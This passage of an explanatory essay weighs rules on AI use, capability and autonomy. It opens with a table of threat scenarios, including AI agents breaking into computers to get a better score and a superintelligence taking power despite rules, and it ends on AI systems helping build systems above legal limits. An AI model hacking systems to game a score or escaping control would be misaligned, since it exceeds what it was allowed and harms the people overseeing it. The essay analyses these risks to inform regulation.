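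| A general replaces soldiers with obedient machines | Works only if it covers the armed forces | Catches some systems, but modest ones may be enough | Does little, because the general gives the orders |
| AI agents break into computers to get a better score | Weak, because nobody approved that use | Can require tests before release | Works best, by limiting what agents may do alone |
| A superintelligence takes power | Too late once the system ignores rules | Can stop developers from building it | Helps only while the system respects its limits |

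Rules on how AI may be used suit narrow AI because its makers know the range of things it will do. They suit general AI less well because nobody can list everything people will do with it or it might do by itself. These rules also depend on a government that obeys its own courts, so a ban on face recognition would protect Parisians much better than Uyghurs.

Capability is hard to define in law. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is based on the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing. The Commission can change the threshold and add individual models to the top group, but it can only add models it knows about. A training threshold also misses the danger from large numbers of less capable systems, such as a million AI agents that are each only as good as a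 skilled professional.

Autonomy is probably the most relevant property for the agents of 2026, and lawmakers have done the least about it. It is difficult to regulate through developers alone because a customer can turn a model into an agent in an afternoon, so a rule would also have to bind whoever runs the system. Requiring a human in the loop achieves little if the human has no authority, as with Australia's aged-care assessors, or no time, as with an executive approving 1,000 decisions a week. A stronger rule would name the person who can overrule the system and require the organisation to show that it could keep working if that person switched the system off.

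Of the three kinds of rules, only those about capability could prevent a superintelligence from existing, so they matter most if people would get no second chance. But a ban that covered only superintelligence might come too late. If AI systems take over AI research, a system just below the legal limit could help build one above it within months, perhaps before a regulator had finished testing the first system. An effective ban would therefore have to restrict the automation of AI research, which companies are already pursuing with general AI.
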